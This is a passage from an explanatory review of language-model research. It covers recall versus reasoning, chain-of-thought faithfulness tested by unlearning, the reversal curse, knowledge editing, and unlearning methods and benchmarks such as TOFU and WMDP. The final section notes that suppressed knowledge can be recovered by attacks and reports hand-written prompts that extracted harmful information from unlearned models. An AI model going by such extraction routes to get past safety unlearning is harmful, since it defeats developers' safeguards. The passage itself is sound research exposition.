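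The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers tested the path by changing activity inside the original model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They then suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found by giving the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

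If the model had only a stored link from the sentence to Austin, substituting California for Texas in the intermediate step should not have produced California's capital. The model must have been able to use the state as an input to a further step. But the swap doesn't show how much the stored link contributed to the original answer, because a strong enough signal for California could have overridden it. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs, and their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

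Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found that the same swap also works on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google. At every layer, a language model holds a list of numbers for each word in the prompt. A "lens" converts one of these lists into the word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. At the word "Dallas", the lens could detect Texas well before the final layers. When the researchers replaced Texas with California at that word, the model's answer changed from Austin, with a probability of 92%, to Sacramento, with 89%. Across a larger set of questions about cities, such swaps could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time.

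The lens also detected the state or country at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, but the model didn't use it there. Someone who had only read "Texas" at that position could easily have mistaken it for a step in the model's reasoning. This is a good reason to distrust claims about internal reasoning that rest on such readings without an intervention to test them.

### How much a model can do without writing

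A model produces each word in one pass through a fixed number of layers (34 in Gemma-3-4B), so every internal step has to fit into that pass. Nwadike and colleagues argue that one pass can carry out a fixed sequence of operations but is poorly suited to a search whose length depends on what it finds along the way. Writing the steps down removes this limit, because the model can use its earlier results as input to further passes. In an idealised model, t written steps can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine t steps.

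This theory doesn't predict how many unwritten steps an actual model can manage, but Zahedi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They asked Gemma to reason step by step and used their lenses to look for the correct answer before the model had written any reasoning. The answer was already the top word somewhere inside the model for 89% to 92% of questions that needed only retrieval, and for 39% to 63% of questions that needed several linked facts or steps. Wrong alternatives reached the top at most 5% of the time. In ordering puzzles, the answer appeared only when the model wrote its last few steps.

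These experiments suggest that Gemma often finds an answer before it writes out its reasoning, but that it needs written reasoning to solve ordering puzzles. Gemma could have either recalled an early answer or derived it internally. The answer could also have been provisional, in which case the written steps might still have changed it. The experiments didn't count steps, so they don't establish a maximum number.

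Comparing a model's accuracy with and without a chain of thought gives another indication of where its answers came from. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, did this with OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion weights. On formulas taken from school word problems, it scored 89.8% when it wrote out the steps and 33.3% when it answered directly. On capitalising book titles, it scored 26.7% with written steps and 87.5% directly. Li and colleagues think the model could recall well-known titles whole, and that working through them instead gave it more chances to make a mistake.

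### Memorisation one token at a time

A chain of thought can also contain a recited phrase in the middle of a real calculation. To look for such phrases, Li and colleagues gave each token (a word or part of a word) a memorisation score. They used OLMo 2 partly because they could search its training text.

For each token, they took the 20 candidates that the model considered most likely at that point. They then compared the order of the candidates' probabilities with the order of their frequencies in the training text:

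memorisation = rank correlation between the candidates' probabilities and their frequencies

A score of 1 means the model's preferences follow the frequencies exactly, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. The "local" score is based on how often each candidate follows the words just before it. The "long-range" score is based on how often the candidate appears with the five most influential tokens in the question, and the "mid-range" score does the same for the answer written so far. In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" occurred in a list, and wrongly wrote that it was "appearing 5 times". The words "appearing 5" are common in the training text, and the local score for the 5 was 0.81, while the mid-range score was 0.24 and the long-range score was 0.03.

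One language model found the first faulty step in each wrong solution, and another, GPT-4o, picked out the wrong tokens in that step. In ordinary school word problems, the local score was the highest of the three for 67.3% of wrong tokens. In the other tasks and in versions with less common numbers or formats, the share was between 44% and 66%.

One of the three scores is always the highest, even when all of them are low. If the scores behaved alike, the local one would come first about a third of the time. The 67% figure therefore doesn't show that memorisation caused 67% of the errors, though the paper's abstract comes close to that claim.

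More usefully, the scores help find mistakes. In faulty steps from word problems, the highest-scoring token was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a token picked at random. Across all four tasks, the figures were 31.2% and 14.2%.

A high score doesn't establish recitation, because a model that correctly calculates 3 × 7 will rank 21 first, and 21 is presumably also the most common ending of "3 × 7 =" in the training text. Li and colleagues found that correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems. On less common versions of the problems, incorrect steps scored higher, perhaps because the model reproduced familiar phrases that no longer fitted. To find out whether a memorised phrase caused a mistake, one would have to change what the model had memorised and see whether the mistake went away.

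### Unlearning a step and asking again

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues make this sort of change to the weights in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) to measure parametric faithfulness, which is whether a chain of thought reflects information in the weights that the model uses to answer. Deleting a sentence from the written chain wouldn't show this, because the model could recover the missing information from its weights.

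They first ask a question with and without a chain of thought, and keep it only if the answers agree. They split the chain into sentences, unlearn one sentence and ask the question again without a chain. If the answer changes, they count the sentence as one the model was using. They repeat this for every sentence, always starting from the original model, and call the whole chain faithful if unlearning any sentence changes the answer.

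*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which reuses the method, sets out the formula that drives the unlearning. For a sentence with probability p₀ in the original model and p in the changed one, training reduces

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive constant. The value shrinks towards zero as p falls, so training makes the sentence less likely. A further term penalises changes to the model's predictions for sentences from other questions.

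Tutek and colleagues tried this on four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The share of questions where the answer changed ranged from 22% to 71%. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, more answers changed than when they put a mistake into the written chain instead. The models otherwise seemed intact, since on average about 95% or more of their answers to other questions in the same set stayed the same, and their general test scores hardly changed.

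The researchers treat these figures as a lower bound, because a model with several ways of reaching an answer may still reach it after losing one of them. The method also leaves out every question where writing the steps changed the model's answer, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out.

Telling recall from derivation also depends on which sentence the model has unlearned. Suppose a chain of thought says that refracting means bending light, and ends by saying that eyeglasses are a good example of an object that refracts light. The overall measure counts a changed answer after unlearning either sentence. If unlearning the definition changes the answer, the model may well have been reasoning from the definition. A change after unlearning the last sentence shows very little, because that sentence more or less states the answer, and unlearning it would have the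 same effect on a model that had simply stored the answer.

### What happens when the unlearned text is irrelevant

If a model's answer changes after it unlearns a sentence of its reasoning, that is evidence that the answer depended on the sentence only if unlearning other text would have left the answer unchanged. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* by repeating the procedure with two kinds of control text. One control replaced each sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length from another chain, and the other shuffled the words of the original sentence.

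| What Llama-3 8B unlearned | Questions where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| A sentence from its own chain | 36.3% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 22.1% |
| A sentence from its own chain, with the words shuffled | 24.7% |

In one example, the model changed its answer to the eyeglasses question after unlearning the sentence about eyeglasses, but also after unlearning "It could take years or even decades for them to decompose naturally".

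Unlearning irrelevant text can change 22% of answers, even though tests on other questions mostly found at least 95% of answers unchanged. This is probably partly because the measure gives each question several chances to change. If unlearning any one sentence changes an answer 5% of the time, a chain of five sentences will produce at least one change with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This assumes that the chances are independent, which they probably aren't, but it fits the study's finding that longer chains had more changed answers, including in both controls.

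Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest subtracting the control figure, which leaves 14.2 percentage points when the control uses irrelevant sentences and 11.6 when it uses shuffled ones. This remaining difference suggests that the sentences' content matters. They admit that subtraction may not isolate the effect of content cleanly, since a model might guess the meaning of a shuffled sentence, and some sentences disturb the weights more than others. Subtraction also doesn't identify which answers changed for the right reason. To test a single question, the experimenter would need to repeat the control with many irrelevant sentences and see how often the answer stayed the same.

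The differences were much smaller in a version of the model with 70 billion weights. Mitsuhashi and colleagues hypothesize that larger models may have more ways to reach the same answer, so losing one sentence affects them less. They haven't tested this.

### Answers that come from both

If a model can reach the same answer by several routes, asking whether it recalled the answer or derived it can be misleading. In the Dallas example, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have had both a shortcut to Austin and a two-step inference, and the inference used two recalled facts. Training can also strengthen recall and reasoning together, as it did with the Knights and Knaves puzzles.

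An intervention can show that a step contributes to an answer, as the swap from Texas to California did. Showing that nothing else contributed is much harder. Attribution covers only a sample of the training text, and the traced paths leave out much of what the model does, so either method could miss a stored answer. Even if a stored answer were found, the model might have given the same answer without it. To test this, an experimenter would have to disable the stored answer while leaving intact the facts and methods needed to derive it. The results with irrelevant sentences show how difficult that is with current unlearning methods.

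## What does it show when an answer fails under rephrasing, reversal or use?

A model can store a fact and still get a question about it wrong. Suppose a model can't say where Oasis played their first show. It may never have encoded the fact, or it may have encoded it but be unable to retrieve it from this question. Another model might answer "the Boardwalk" and be able to state that the Boardwalk was a club in Manchester, yet fail to say which city the show was in. That model can recall both facts but doesn't draw the conclusion that follows from them.

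A wrong answer could therefore mean that the fact is missing, that it is hard to reach, or that it is reachable but unconnected to the model's other knowledge. Further questions can help tell which. If the model can finish a passage that leads up to the fact, the fact probably isn't missing. If it also answers plain questions about the fact, in any wording, the fact isn't hard to reach either, and the remaining question is whether the model can use it. These questions all concern the same fact, unlike tests that change a problem's numbers or rules and so change the correct answer.

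### Encoded facts and known facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion tried to separate facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

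Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded the fact. In one, the model sees the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and has to continue it. In the other, the passage ends with a question asking for the bassist's name. Four more come without the passage. Two ask in different words who the bassist was, and two ask which band he formed. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these four.

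The model answers each question eight times, and another language model marks the answers. The grade for a question is

g = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

which leaves out the few answers that are too vague to mark. A model passes a question if g is above 0.5. It has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two questions with the passage, and it knows the fact if it passes all four of the plain questions. The researchers chose 0.5 because it is a simple majority, and they report that their findings don't depend on it. They test encoding without thinking, so that the model has less chance to reason its way to the missing name. They test knowledge both with and without thinking, which gives five profiles:

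| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The researchers collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 models. The strongest models, such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25% to 33% of these encoded facts without thinking (the paper also gives this range as 26% to 34%) and 11% to 12% with thinking. Most of their errors were therefore about facts they had encoded.

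In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model hadn't encoded fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion. Recall failures became more common as models grew, because larger models had more stored facts. These failures reached as much as 40% of facts when models answered without thinking.

Rare facts show the same difference between storing and recalling. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers had mostly explained errors about rare facts by saying that models hadn't stored them.

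Some of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two questions, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right each time it answers a question, with or without the passage. With eight attempts, it passes a given question 59% of the time. If its results on different questions are independent, it will count as having encoded 84% of the facts and knowing 12%, even though it does equally well on every type of question. With a 90% chance of being right, the figures are almost 100% and 98%. The definitions therefore exaggerate the gap mainly for facts that the model is unsure of.

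The passage may also contain clues that let a model guess the missing name. The researchers limited this by choosing facts that are hard to guess. They note that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, so the share of encoded facts could be much lower for other material.

### When the wording changes

For each plain question, Calderon and colleagues wrote one version that stays close to the article and another that sounds more like something a person would ask, with phrases such as "three guys from Friends Again". They found no significant difference between the two versions in 104 statistical tests, after correcting for the number of tests.

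The tests compared overall performance, so their result and the example of a model that completes a sentence with "Berlin" and then answers "Hamburg" when the sentence changes can both be true. If the new wording turned 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the average would stay the same even though a tenth of the results had changed. The researchers also removed ambiguous questions, so their result doesn't cover the vaguer questions people ask.

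Asking each version of a question several times helps show why a model fails under rephrasing. If the model is right eight times out of eight with one wording and never with the other, it has almost certainly stored the fact but can't retrieve it from the second wording. If it is right four times out of eight with both, the wording probably isn't the problem. The model may have low confidence in the answer or be choosing between two plausible guesses.

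### When the question runs backwards

Reversing a question has a much larger effect. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that goes from B to A, and gave the problem that name. They trained GPT-3 on facts about made-up celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always began with the name and others always with the description. They included 30 paraphrases of each fact, then asked questions that the model hadn't seen in training.

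| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model could handle a fact that was reworded but not one that was reversed. When it had been trained on a fact with the name first and was then prompted with the description, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

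Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents and asked for the child, it was right for only 33%, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Cruise as her son. The researchers treat this result as tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, which probably mentions Cruise before his mother far more often than the other way round.

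Deriving "B is A" from "A is B" is about as short as a derivation can be, and GPT-4 did it easily when "A is B" was in its prompt. The model had learned the premise and could apply the rule, but training on the premise didn't lead it to the conclusion. More data doesn't necessarily solve this. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that most facts are rare even in trillions of words of text, so a model may see many of them in only one order. To address this, they trained models on reversed text as well.

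WikiProfile found a milder version of the problem in newer models. Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it could recall 82.9% when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia article and 74% when the question reversed it. On multiple-choice questions, reversal made no difference for four of the 13 models, and the other nine did better on the reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a failure to recall the answer.

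The multiple-choice results may not show this much, because a list of options can turn a reversed question into a forward one. Given four bands, a model can recall who formed each and pick the one that matches Bobby Paterson, even if it couldn't recall the band from his name alone.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found evidence that models do something like this. They trained six models on the invented celebrities and asked for the name that matched a description, either as an open question or as a choice among four names that included the right one. When training had stated a fact with the name first, the models scored no more than 3.9% on open questions but 65% to 78% with the four names. When the description had come first, they scored 85% to 94% on open questions but only 22% to 31% with the four names, about what guessing would give.

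When Lin and colleagues had some of the models write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually started from a name. In one case, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" was Uriah Hawthorne in the training text, but the model wrote that it was Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, and chose him. So success on a reversed multiple-choice question is good evidence that the model has stored the fact, but weak evidence that it can recall the fact in both directions.

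Even a model that answers in both directions may not have a single fact that works both ways. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used training methods in which the model fills in hidden parts of a sentence. On the invented celebrities, this raised reverse accuracy from about zero to 45% for one model and 86% for another. When they never hid the name, so the model never had to predict it from the description, reverse accuracy went back to zero.

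Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two states were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably tell from the change between states whether the second was for the fact's reverse or for some other fact. They take this to mean that the models had stored two separate entries, although their classifier could have missed a more complicated link. If they are right, a model that answers in both directions is reciting two facts rather than deriving one from the other.

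### Thinking as a way to reach a fact

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the WikiProfile facts that the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It helped most where recall was weakest. For GPT-5, thinking narrowed the gap between forward and reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

There are a few possible reasons for this. Thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by chance. It might let the model infer the fact from others, or it might help the model reach the stored fact. More varied answers wouldn't make a model more consistently right, but models trained to think did become more consistent. (Gemma 3 models, which the researchers only prompted to think, got more questions right occasionally and fewer right reliably.)

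Calderon and colleagues think the models were mainly recalling stored facts. Thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts the models hadn't encoded, so it worked better when the fact was stored. But a model that hasn't encoded a fact about an obscure band probably lacks related facts too, which would make the missing one harder to infer. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that recall is still the simpler explanation, because the questions don't require a chain of reasoning.

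They call it "inference without encoding" when a model fails both questions with the passage but knows the fact when it thinks. The model may be deriving a fact that it can't recall, or it may have encoded the fact in a way that the two questions missed. The second is probably rare for facts that are easy to reach, since less than 0.5% of facts were known without thinking but classed as not encoded. For facts that are hard to reach, nobody can tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

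For a model that has encoded 95% of the facts, this profile can cover at most about 1% of them, because thinking recovers less than a fifth of the remaining 5%. The share is small partly because the researchers excluded facts that are easy to guess, so it doesn't show how often models infer facts in general. Some of the facts in the "recall with thinking" profile could also have been inferred.

Some cases are hard to classify even when the chain of thought is visible. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5-Flash to name the tenth king of Nepal. It answered wrongly without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth and gave the model the other facts with thinking switched off, and it still answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of about the same length instead,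 it named the seventh king.

The model must have recalled the tenth king's name, because the names of the first nine don't imply it. But the right answer also depended on counting, and the model could use the list to keep track of its place. The answer seems to be partly recalled and partly derived.

The model also answered correctly less often when its chain contained a false fact. On one set of questions, Gekhman and colleagues found that chains containing only true facts led to the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. On another set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared chains for the same question. The model could be using the facts as premises, though a false fact could also prompt it to recall the wrong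 answer.

Developers can also train a model to think in ways that help it recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for answering trivia questions correctly, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. They count any chain of thought as good if it helps the model recall the answer, and say the reasoning "need not be deductive or human-interpretable".

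Columbia University's *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have* reports that the model's score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on the trivia set it had trained for. The score also rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. On SimpleQA, a harder set, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. Training may have taught the model some new trivia, so the improvement on the other sets is better evidence that it had learned to recall facts it had already stored.

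The training often made the reasoning less necessary. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid". The trained model directly answered Rudyard Kipling. In this case, training seems to have helped the model recall the answer rather than reason better.

### Defining a concept and using it

A model that reliably states a definition may still be unable to apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding" in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then asked each model to identify, produce and edit examples of the concepts it had defined correctly.

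The models failed on 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. On classification, they gave the wrong answer about 27.5% of the time, which the paper reports as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It recognised afterwards that the word didn't fit the scheme.

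Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this undermines the use of human exams to test models. An exam can cover only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but this is usually enough for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, not seven, will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes. Examiners can therefore choose a small set of questions, S, that rules out all the usual misunderstandings. If f is a person's interpretation of the concept and f* is the correct one, then

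f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*

The researchers call S a keystone set. The implication covers only interpretations people might have. A model that misunderstands in some other way could answer every question in S correctly and still fail elsewhere, so passing wouldn't show that it understands the concept.

This argument is sound, but a definition is probably not a keystone for people. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions without understanding them. The philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead worried about this in *The Aims of Education* (1929), where he called keeping knowledge from becoming inert "the central problem of all education". Inert knowledge is knowledge a person can state but not use, such as foreign vocabulary that a student remembers in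 an exam but not in conversation.

One explanation is that people tie what they learn to the situation where they learned it, and recall it only in very similar situations. Models similarly recall facts more easily when a question is close to their training text. So a gap between defining a concept and using it isn't unique to models. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give the tasks to people, so we can't tell how much larger the gap is for models.

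The LessWrong post also objects to doubling the error rates, and halves the figures for all three tasks. But only the classification rates were doubled, so the 40% figures for generation and editing are correct. The post's objection to the psychology questions is stronger. These used 40 messages from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts labelled the messages, but whether a message shows a particular bias can be a matter of judgement, so a wrong answer to one of these questions is weaker evidence than a failed rhyme.

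Another of the paper's tests doesn't need a human comparison. The researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then classify it as one or the other in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time. A contradiction shows that the model made a mistake either in producing the example or in classifying it.

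o3-mini did much worse when models wrote new questions, answered them and marked the answers. It disagreed with the expected mark about a third of the time. But such a disagreement doesn't have to come from a wrong answer. In the paper's own illustration, Claude wrote a question about two people whose father's grandfather and mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that they were third cousins, and then didn't accept the answer when marking it. The answer was right, so the mistake was in the marking. Mancoridis and colleagues count this as misunderstanding too, although it could also be a slip.

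It isn't always clear that such failures happen because the model can't connect a definition to its uses. Writing a poem takes more than knowing the rhyme scheme, just as many people who can describe a somersault can't do one. GPT-4o noticed its own mistake, so it could evidently use the definition to judge the poem, if not to write it. The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be out of date.

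### Whether a changed fact changes its consequences

Changing a fact is a more direct test of whether a model connects it to its consequences. Knowledge editing alters a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. If an edit makes a model place Dallas in California, the model should also name Sacramento as the capital of the state containing Dallas. If it still answers Austin, the edit has changed the fact but not the answer that depends on it.

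In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues call such further changes ripple effects. They built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to measure these effects and found that the leading editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best.

*MQuAKE* (2023) reports a similar failure for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. After edits based on real changes in the world, all but one of the editing methods made the model almost perfect at stating the new facts. But it answered questions that combined several facts much less accurately than the unedited model did. It did substantially better when it wrote out the facts before answering, so it could recall the edited facts but had trouble using them without writing them down. Making many edits at once lowered accuracy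 further.

A model may also fail a combined question because it gets the other fact wrong. If it gives the edited fact 90% of the time and the other fact 80% of the time, and the two are independent, it will give both 72% of the time. A score of 72% on the combined questions would therefore not be evidence that the model fails to connect the facts. *MQuAKE* and its successors include questions about each fact as well as the combined question, so researchers can check for this.

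*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes such a test, again with GPT-J. The test measures whether the model gives the edited fact when the question is reworded, whether it still gives the unedited fact, and whether it can combine the two. The model needs the edited fact first in 240 of the questions and second in 359. This order could matter because, if an editor changes the capital of Texas, the model might give the new capital only when the prompt mentions Texas, and a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas doesn't mention it. *ChainEdit* (2025), which tries to make edits spread by following logical rules, calls this kind of generalisation the most challenging part of the problem.

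The old consequence may also be stored separately, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin that Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to have. An edit that moved Dallas to California could leave such a shortcut in place. The model would then recite the old answer, and the failure would be weak evidence about whether it can use the new fact.

Editing is also an unusual way for a model to learn a fact, so the editing methods may cause some of these failures. But the reversal curse shows that ordinary training can have a similar result. Berglund and colleagues' models could use a new fact from the prompt but not from their weights. To check what went wrong after an edit, a tester can have the model state the new fact before it answers. If it states the fact correctly and then gets the consequence right, it could recall the fact and reason from it, but didn't do both when it answered directly.

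## Has unlearning removed a fact or only blocked the answer?

Suppose a developer uses unlearning to try to remove a woman's birth year from a model, and the model then answers "I don't know" when asked for it. That answer alone doesn't show whether the year is gone from the weights (removal) or is still stored there and the model has learned not to give it (suppression).

Suppression may be enough if the developer only wants ordinary users to stop seeing the year. It is riskier when someone is trying to extract the answer or when others will train the model further, because either could undo the block.

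### The retraining standard

The strictest standard compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define unlearning this way. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Unlearning F succeeds if the result is approximately indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on D without F. Training involves chance, so two retrained models would have different weights, and the definition compares probability distributions. In a common version, for every set S of possible models,

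P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both 0, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier with one procedure than with the other.

A developer could meet this standard by retraining, but large models train on trillions of words, and few developers could afford to start again after each request. They may also no longer have the original data or training set-up. Checking a cheaper method is difficult too. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Thudi and colleagues that nobody can audit unlearning in certain settings, even with a complete record of the training.

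The retraining standard requires removing the influence of particular data, which may not remove a fact. If a publisher withdraws a book that gives the date of a battle, but a hundred other books in the training data also give it, the retrained model will probably know the date. If it does, a properly unlearned model should know it too.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, judge removal by whether the unlearned weights still carry information about the fact. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the correct year, or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the true answer been 1949. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the unlearned weights, Y is the answer, and I is the information that one carries about the other. A model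 that has learned to always answer 1949 fails this test, because anyone who knows how it was unlearned can work out the right year from its wrong answer.

### How unlearning methods work

Ordinary training raises the probability p that the model gives to its training text. Gradient ascent does the opposite for the forget set, by minimising

gradient ascent loss = log p

Log p has no lowest value, so training keeps pushing it down just as hard however unlikely the answer becomes. The model can then start to fail at everything else, which researchers call catastrophic collapse. A variant called gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

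*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers another fix. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse ones. Its loss is (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p is the current model's probability of the answer and p₀ is the original model's. Tutek and colleagues used the same loss on single sentences of a chain of thought. At the start p equals p₀, and the gradient on log p is as strong as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, it falls to 18% of that strength once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was, and to 2% once it is a hundredth as likely. As β approaches 0, the method becomes gradient ascent. The loss also can't fall below zero, which according to *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) makes training more stable.

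Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the model's internal activity instead of the probability of its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it under another name in *The WMDP Benchmark*. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, training pushes the activity at a chosen layer towards a fixed random pattern when the model reads text from the forget set, and keeps it close to the original model's when it reads text from the retain set. The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the forbidden subject comes up.

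None of these losses measures how much information about the fact is left in the weights. A model can satisfy the first two by making an answer unlikely and the third by scrambling its response to certain text, so researchers have to test whether the fact has also been removed.

### What TOFU and WMDP measure

TOFU uses invented facts to make the comparison with retraining practical. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 make up 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They train an existing model on all 200 authors and then try to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. For comparison, they train another copy of the original model on only the authors to be retained, which takes little compute because they don't have to repeat the pre-training.

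For each question about a forgotten author, they calculate

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer

after rewording the right answer and adjusting for length. Suppose the original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and the wrong ones an average of 0.05, so that the ratio is 0.1. A model that has never read about the author has little reason to prefer any answer, and its ratio should be near 1. If unlearning pushes the right answer down to 0.0005, the ratio is 100. That model doesn't resemble one that never learned the fact, because it treats the right answer as something to avoid.

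A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the comparison model, and a high score means the test found no clear difference. With two authors to forget, there are only 40 questions, so the test can easily miss a moderate difference. Even so, none of the methods Maini and colleagues tried unlearned the authors effectively.

Some methods go too far. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that several standard methods left models giving mostly nonsense answers about forgotten authors, so their answers shared much less wording with the correct ones than the retrained model's answers did. A model that had never heard of an author would at least make up a plausible biography. A test that scores forgetting only by how little of the correct answer appears would rate the nonsense highest.

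WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests unlearning with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. The questions cover knowledge close to dangerous information but leave out the most sensitive details. Li and colleagues count unlearning as successful if accuracy on these questions falls while scores on general tests such as MMLU hold up. They don't compare the result with a model trained without the hazardous material.

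The questions have four options, so a model that has lost the knowledge should get about 25% right. A model that still has the knowledge but picks at random whenever the subject comes up will get the same score. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in RMU models with automated attacks and with simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and recovered none. Failed attacks are weak evidence of removal, though, because according to Deeb and Roger, people later got such models to give harmful information by writing prompts by hand.

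A more recent benchmark asks about the same facts in different ways. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, made a small Llama model unlearn 25 facts about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, one of which is that it broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. They counted a fact as known if any of several wordings brought it out. When they trained on direct questions only, they got these results:

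| Model | Facts known from direct questions | Facts known from reversed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 100% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 16% | 92% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% |

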